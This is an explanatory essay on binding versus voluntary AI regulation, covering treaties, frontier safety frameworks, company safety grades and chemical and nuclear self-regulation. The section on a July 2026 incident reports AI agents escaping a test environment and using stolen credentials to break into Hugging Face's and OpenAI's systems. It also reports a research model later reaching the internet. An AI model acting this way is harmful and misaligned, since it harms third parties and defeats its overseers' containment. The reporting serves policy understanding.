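# Binding international regulation of AI and the role of advocacy and self-regulation

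## What makes a rule on AI binding?

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers every rule that limits how people build, sell or use AI systems. Under self-regulation, the companies that build the systems write and publish their own policies and check their own compliance. Legislatures also pass rules, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and states can agree on rules by treaty. Governments, companies and campaigners (people outside industry who organise to change policy) disagree about which of these kinds of rules should govern the most powerful systems, and much of the disagreement is over the word "binding".

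A binding rule, or hard law, is one that states or companies have a legal duty to follow, whether or not anyone enforces it well. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes in which they express a commitment without taking on a legal duty. A rule's legal status alone does not show how much it demands, because some binding rules require almost nothing and some voluntary ones are very exact.

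### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, whereas a narrow one might only recognise faces. Models that were at the frontier three years ago no longer are. This makes "frontier" an awkward legal category, so lawmakers have looked for a measurable criterion.

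The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. For language models, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model capable enough to warrant extra safety duties. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities that early. Compute is still an imperfect stand-in for those capabilities, which are what lawmakers care about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, and a model can also gain a good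 deal from extra computation after training, while it works on an answer.

Few organisations can afford to train frontier models. The leading models come from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Meta also trains large models. The nearest competitors are Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which often publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is in Paris. A rule that bound the United States and China would therefore reach nearly every frontier developer. If neither country joined, the rule would reach most of these companies only through the markets where they sell.

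### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the yes-or-no question "is it law?" with three questions of degree. *Obligation* is the extent to which a commitment is legally binding, so that others can judge an actor's conduct by the rules and procedures of law. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently.

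Abbott and colleagues' model of hard law is a domestic statute that sets a numerical cap on emissions of a pollutant. It binds everyone in the country, and courts and regulators apply it. Lawyers commonly call any binding rule hard law, but Abbott and colleagues require at least obligation and delegation to be high. They deliberately left compliance out of the definition, because if a rule had to change behaviour to count as law, nobody could ask whether making a rule into law changes behaviour.

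Legal obligation mostly changes how other states may respond to a breach, rather than whether states comply. Under a binding agreement, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, retaliate, for instance by withdrawing an equivalent concession. Under a non-binding agreement, it can complain and apply political pressure. Governments seem to think the difference matters, since they take great care over which kind of text they sign.

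Three AI instruments show how widely the scores can vary. The first is a company's own safety policy, or frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy can be quite exact about tests and thresholds. But the company wrote it, can change it and judges its own performance, so obligation and delegation are both low unless a law raises them.

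The New Delhi Declaration, which governments adopted at an AI summit in India in February 2026, scores low throughout. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and that it contains voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Both the United States and China endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The wording of the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published also shows that the declaration isn't binding, since the participants open with what they "believe" about AI, whereas a treaty would state what each party "shall" do.

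The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius. The treaty's articles use "shall" and will bind the states that join once it takes effect. But one article requires each party only to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and no court has final authority to decide them.

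The table compares these AI instruments with older agreements. The scores for the older agreements come from Abbott and colleagues, and the AI instruments are scored by the same criteria.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
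| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| A company's own safety policy | Low | Varies, sometimes high | Low |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Low | Low | Low |

The Helsinki Final Act shows that a promise can be exact without having legal force. The Cold War blocs promised, among other things, to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, so compliance could be checked by counting the days and the troops. But the signatories specified that the text could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, because they wanted to keep it out of international law. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is legally binding and obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but it is hard to prove that even decades of inaction breach that obligation.

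A precise rule is not necessarily strict either. Abbott and colleagues point out that drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a "drive slowly" sign than for a limit of 55. A training-compute threshold can likewise fail to restrain developers if it is higher than what they planned to use. Vague standards such as "do not drive recklessly" work well enough inside a country, where courts gradually settle what counts as reckless. There are few such courts between states, so vagueness weakens a treaty more than a statute, because the governments that a vague duty is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

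### From mandate to national law

Binding obligations between states have three sources: treaties, customary international law (what states consistently do because they take it to be law) and general principles of law (Villalobos and Maas, 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). Proposals for AI mostly concern treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement under international law by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. Most declarations are non-binding "soft law", but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

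A treaty usually begins with a *mandate*, in which a group of states decides to start talks and what they should cover. Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council of Europe's first round of work ended in a recommendation for a binding treaty on both public and private activities, and that a committee was given the task of drafting one only after that. *Negotiation* follows, and states that never meant to accept much can weaken the text at this stage.

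*Adoption* fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind any state to it. At an international conference, adoption requires a vote of two-thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Some forums instead require consensus, so one objecting state can block the text.

Signing a treaty does not usually make it binding on a state. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification takes on no positive duties under it, although it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. States rarely commit themselves to a large multilateral treaty by signing it, although news reports often describe the signing ceremony as the moment of commitment.

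A state commits itself to a treaty through *ratification*, a word that covers two acts. At home, a government may need its legislature's approval; an American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Internationally, the state must then deposit a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty, and only this second act commits it to other states. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. States that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that it will not apply some provision, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose.

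A treaty does not bind even the states that have ratified it until its *entry into force*, which normally requires a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state. Such a minimum participation clause protects early joiners from taking on duties that their rivals have not accepted. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications. As of mid-June 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

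The last step is *national implementation*, which matters more for AI than for many subjects because private companies do most of the work on AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba cannot ratify a treaty, and they generally do not break international law by ignoring one. The government has to put its treaty commitments into a statute, then assign and fund an agency to apply it. If it does not, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the company can continue as before. A treaty can also let governments choose how far to apply it to companies. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private firms through the AI Act, while Ukraine, on signing, promised only "other appropriate measures", according to the declarations on Overheid.nl.

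States can agree on binding rules in stages. A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals and institutions first and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas describe what such a convention normally contains: objectives, broad commitments that are binding even though they are vague, and bodies to continue the process, typically a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. Usually only states that have joined the convention can join its protocols. The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, states accepted a general duty to protect the ozone layer, mostly in language that Abbott and colleagues call "hortatory", and two years later they added precise, elaborate rules in the Montreal Protocol. Nothing forces states to follow a framework convention with protocols, and how often they do so matters for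 the design of any AI treaty.

### Why people want binding rules, and why others resist them

The simplest argument for international rules is that AI risks cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model from another to break into computers in a third, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can recall the copies. A state that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. Villalobos and Maas argue that international coordination would help with many of AI's problems and may be necessary for some. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), arguing that existing efforts do not seem on track to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems, and that states should therefore adopt a framework convention quickly.

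The usual reason given for making common rules binding is competition. Suppose two developers would each spend another six months on safety tests if the other did the same. A developer that tests alone loses customers, so both release early, even though both would prefer that both test longer. Governments that fear falling behind a rival face the same problem. A voluntary pledge does little to solve it, because each side can suspect the other of free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself. A shared legal duty could remove that suspicion, but only if it covered the serious competitors and each had some way of knowing that the others complied.

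Opponents worry first that binding rules would come too early. Lawmakers would be setting duties for a technology that may look different in two years, and treaties are slow to correct. According to the United Nations guide, amending a treaty requires the consent of all parties unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under the Council of Europe convention, too, an approved amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. This is a fair objection to writing a compute threshold into the body of a treaty. It has less force against a framework convention, which leaves the details to protocols, or against a treaty that allows withdrawal. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. But an easy exit also weakens the reassurance that made a binding rule attractive.

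Testing and licensing also slow innovation because they delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Some critics worry more about concentrated power. Enforcing limits on frontier AI would require the authority to inspect data centres and perhaps shut them down, and a government or international body with that authority could abuse it. Supporters answer that a few companies already hold much of this power, with less accountability. Even if that is true, moving the power to an international agency would not necessarily make it safer.

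Governments also object to binding rules because they want to keep control of AI, which they regard as a source of military and economic strength. Few want outsiders deciding what they may build. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence. Soft law can be useful here. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements even though hard ones have real advantages. Non-binding texts can also shape expectations and prepare the way for harder agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, but states later put much the same rights into a binding covenant.

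Much of the disagreement stems from differing views on how bad the first serious failure is likely to be. Letting countries experiment and copy what works is reasonable if AI's harms arrive gradually, but if a single model could cause a catastrophe, countries would learn what works too late to prevent it. Villalobos and Maas favour a middle course in which a convention of wide scope sets specific duties from the start on issues where states already converge and leaves the rest to protocols.

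## How far do AI companies regulate themselves?

The case for binding rules depends partly on how well voluntary ones work. If frontier developers reliably tested their models, fixed the problems they found and stopped when they couldn't fix them, a statute or treaty would add little. Companies have been promising roughly this since 2023, first to governments and then in their own policies. They have done a good deal that no law required, but several have also weakened their promise to stop, which would be the most expensive one to keep.

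### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their models' weights (the parameters that make up a model), reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models could do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to use AI to address society's great problems, were so broad that almost any company could claim to be keeping them. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept any of the eight commitments.

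In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered each question for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

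The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores varied even more between commitments. Labelling of AI-generated images and sound averaged 92%, but that average includes companies that got the points without making models that generate either. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but this was little sacrifice because customers want to know them. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was only 34%, and just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements for giving the government non-public information.

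Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit only the lower one.) If the scores reflect what companies do, this is a serious gap, because anyone who steals the weights has the model and can remove any safeguards the developer built around it. But the scores may not reflect actual practice, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security and some of the eleven develop few models of their own.

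The next set of promises was easier to check. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the common safety commitments that leading AI companies agreed to at a summit in South Korea that May. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later.

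Not all of the companies kept their commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in the month of the deadline that companies had fallen short, according to its press release (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, later counted twelve companies with published policies, compared with the twenty that had signed (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Two of those seven, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish one.

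Not every existing framework resulted from the Seoul summit. The first item in OpenAI's (2025) progress report on the summit commitments was a framework the company had published in December 2023, five months before the summit.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a series of if-then rules. The company picks a harm it wants to prevent, describes the capability that would let a model cause it, and tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

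OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, is a fairly typical example. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area of risk has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at the Critical threshold would open new ones.

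The test has to measure what a model can do, which is often more than it will do when asked. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. So the leading developers test versions without the usual refusals and give them extra tools, which makes the results more informative but also makes the tests more dangerous.

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, overseen by a committee of the board, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

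Astra was the first model to reach the upper threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release the model, but only under certain conditions. A week later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that, among other new safeguards, the company would monitor everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and would test its alignment before letting more staff use it (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In this case the process worked roughly as designed, with a test result leading to a public designation and then to specific precautions.

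Companies disagree on how severe a potential harm must be for their safety policies to apply. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covers harms involving more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than OpenAI's policy requires. Google DeepMind gives no figure. Anthropic has two policies. The one it wrote to comply with new laws starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its older voluntary policy addresses extreme outcomes such as threats to human existence. These figures define only the harm, and the capability thresholds are rarely numerical. Expert reviewers consulted by the Future of Life Institute complained that outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

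OpenAI has a second document, written to comply with laws in California and elsewhere that now require such frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI can drop those extra practices without anyone's permission.

### Grading the companies

The *AI Safety Index* of summer 2026 is broader than the White House study. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The overall grade is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

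| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
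| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Some of the findings behind the grades are more useful than the grades. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. It also told the institute that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

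The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and one of the seven graders runs an advocacy group. An industry panel would probably have given higher grades. The graders' leanings matter for the letter grades, which rest on judgement, but much less for facts such as whether Mistral has published a framework. The White House study used a stricter method that left less room for opinion, and it put the same three developers at the top.

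Still, both studies rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. This kind of scoring can show whether a policy exists, what it promises and how it has changed, but it cannot distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the public reports, companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. Scores can also be too high. The institute could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful, so a company could raise its score by writing more.

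A company that tests its models may be keeping a promise, or it may be doing what it would have done anyway to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations because neither includes data on similar companies that made no promise. A score for a calm year is also weak evidence of what a company will do once a promise becomes expensive to keep.

### What companies changed in their own rules

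Companies have revised their frameworks several times, strengthening them in some ways and weakening them in others. The table lists the main changes that the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers identified at the three leading developers, plus a later announcement by OpenAI.

| Company and policy, mid-2026 | Added or tightened | Loosened or made conditional on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | New risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model comes out | Version 3.0 replaced a commitment to pause alone with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
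| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI announced a further rewrite in August 2026 | Leaves room to adjust requirements according to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Now covers manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use | Earlier commitments to pause no longer have effect |

Meta's policy of April 2026 likewise has more detail on how a model might escape human control, but a weaker commitment to pause. In general, the companies now look for more kinds of danger and write more about them, but promise less about what they will do if they find one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

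The companies have a real argument for attaching conditions to a promise to stop. A careful developer that stops alone gives up influence it could have used to make AI safer, and a careless rival still builds the dangerous model, perhaps a few months later. A company might also break a promise to stop alone if it came under pressure, in which case it is more honest to withdraw the promise in advance.

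But the condition greatly weakens the promise. Suppose every company agrees to apply its rules strictly only if its serious competitors do the same. Then a single lax competitor releases all the others from that commitment, and the least careful developer at the frontier sets the standard for everyone. A company that makes such a promise also decides for itself whether its rivals are being lax, mostly without seeing what happens inside them. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That seems a little hard on Anthropic, whose framework the panel still judged the best, but a leader's retreat does give the others an excuse.

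All three developers have said they could support a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI did so within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said much the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made its support conditional on many well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping together on terms that outsiders can verify, and no company offered to go first. The companies also didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before exceeding each one. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

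### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

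OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show the full risk. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that they had got past the controls isolating them and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

This exposed a gap in the frameworks. Their most important check comes before deployment, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the same risks during development only if a model reaches the Critical threshold. In this case, the harm came from a test meant to inform such decisions. The index's reviewers, working from evidence that predated the disclosure, had already criticised developers for paying too little attention to the risks of models in internal use.

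OpenAI's response was substantial. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the incident, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). It also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was a real sacrifice, because computing power is a frontier developer's scarcest resource.

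It wasn't enough to prevent a research model from gaining limited access to the internet about a month later, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Under the stricter rules that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out in November, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

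OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long relied on them. With ordinary capability thresholds, work continues unless a test finds something alarming, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show why it is acceptable to continue. In late September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make rigorous arguments difficult. By November OpenAI also required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public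 release.

The two pauses are probably the best evidence in favour of self-regulation so far. A leading company stopped some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. This counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the first round of fixes failed to prevent another lapse. The second pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI decided when to start it and when it was safe to resume work. OpenAI also largely judges its own safety cases, whereas a nuclear regulator can reject an operator's safety case.

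OpenAI itself no longer argues that voluntary rules are enough. Lehane wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI has just borne the burden of stopping alone, so it has an obvious interest in rules that would also bind its competitors, but that interest doesn't make Lehane's description wrong.

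### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders can only judge a company's conduct if people inside can talk to them. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Other safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned during the same weeks.

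The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. According to ABC News, OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the three had mishandled.

Korbak said he had been told that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.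 The researchers also wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous capabilities needs rules about confidential material, and a researcher can break such a rule with good intentions. But OpenAI has given no details, so outsiders can't check its account. The true reason may also make little difference to the effect on other staff, because an employee who sees a colleague lose his job after dealing with an outside investigator is likely to be more careful about what to say to the next one.

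On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. OpenAI's participation is voluntary for now, but the arrangement goes further than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments. It could supply some of the evidence that scores based on public documents lack. How much it supplies will depend on what the assessors can see and whether they can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

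## When does industry self-regulation work?

AI companies have been regulating themselves for only about three years. The American chemical and nuclear industries have done so for decades, with quite different results, and comparing them helps explain when companies follow voluntary rules.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount,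 so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. It used the toxic-release reports that American factories have had to file since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care, and the rest of the industry served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, so that they compared a paint factory with other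 paint factories.

Members polluted more than similar firms at the start, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the main regressions they improved more slowly. That gap lost its statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but this version of the test could learn only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safe conclusion is that membership didn't help, at least with emissions. (The study did not cover accidents, which the codes also addressed.)

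The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years, which the association could have presented as great progress under Responsible Care. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the firms outside it. But it served partly as cover for its members, because a poor performer could join, look like everyone else and carry on as before.

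### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. A presidential panel had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO began with an annual budget of $11 million and a plan to inspect every participating plant each year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

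INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They give each plant a confidential numerical grade and brief its chief executive on their findings. In a presentation on why the system works, Ellis, a former head of INPO, said that pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates help hold plants to account. The insurance link is unusually strong because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the government's own inspectors, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made the companies realise they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

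A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed up INPO's self-regulation. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO a surprising success, and Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, also credited its close monitoring and strong incentives. The evidence that INPO worked is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. Every American plant came under INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the companies were also under pressure from a regulator and a frightening accident. When the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said it would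 have to supplement strong federal regulation.

Other research suggests that the regulator matters. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company that commits under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were the least likely to follow through. So self-regulation seems to work worst on the firms that most need regulating, and Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

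### When keeping a rule pays

Inspections and penalties can make breaking a safety rule more expensive than following it, although competition can undermine this effect. Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 million, and breaking it carries a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, so a firm that cares only about profit follows the rule. In general, such a firm complies if *p* × *F* ≥ *c*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of the rule. Responsible Care did not meet this condition because *p* and *F* were both close to zero.

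In the next case, the firm has an identical rival, and breaking the rule gets a product out sooner. If only one firm breaks the rule, it takes $30 million of profit from the other. The table gives the first firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the rule** | 90 | 60 |
| **Firm breaks the rule** | 110 | 80 |

The firm now earns $20 million more by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both break the rule and earn $80 million each, instead of the $90 million each would have earned if both had followed it. To deter this, the expected penalty must cover the market share at stake as well as the cost of the rule, so it must be $40 million rather than $10 million. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of detection would be just enough.

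Customers could penalize rule-breakers themselves by refusing to buy their products. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer exposed as unsafe earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. But if a lone rule-breaker in the example had a 20% chance of being exposed, it would still expect to earn 0.8 × $130 million = $104 million, more than it would earn by following the rules.

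### The racing model

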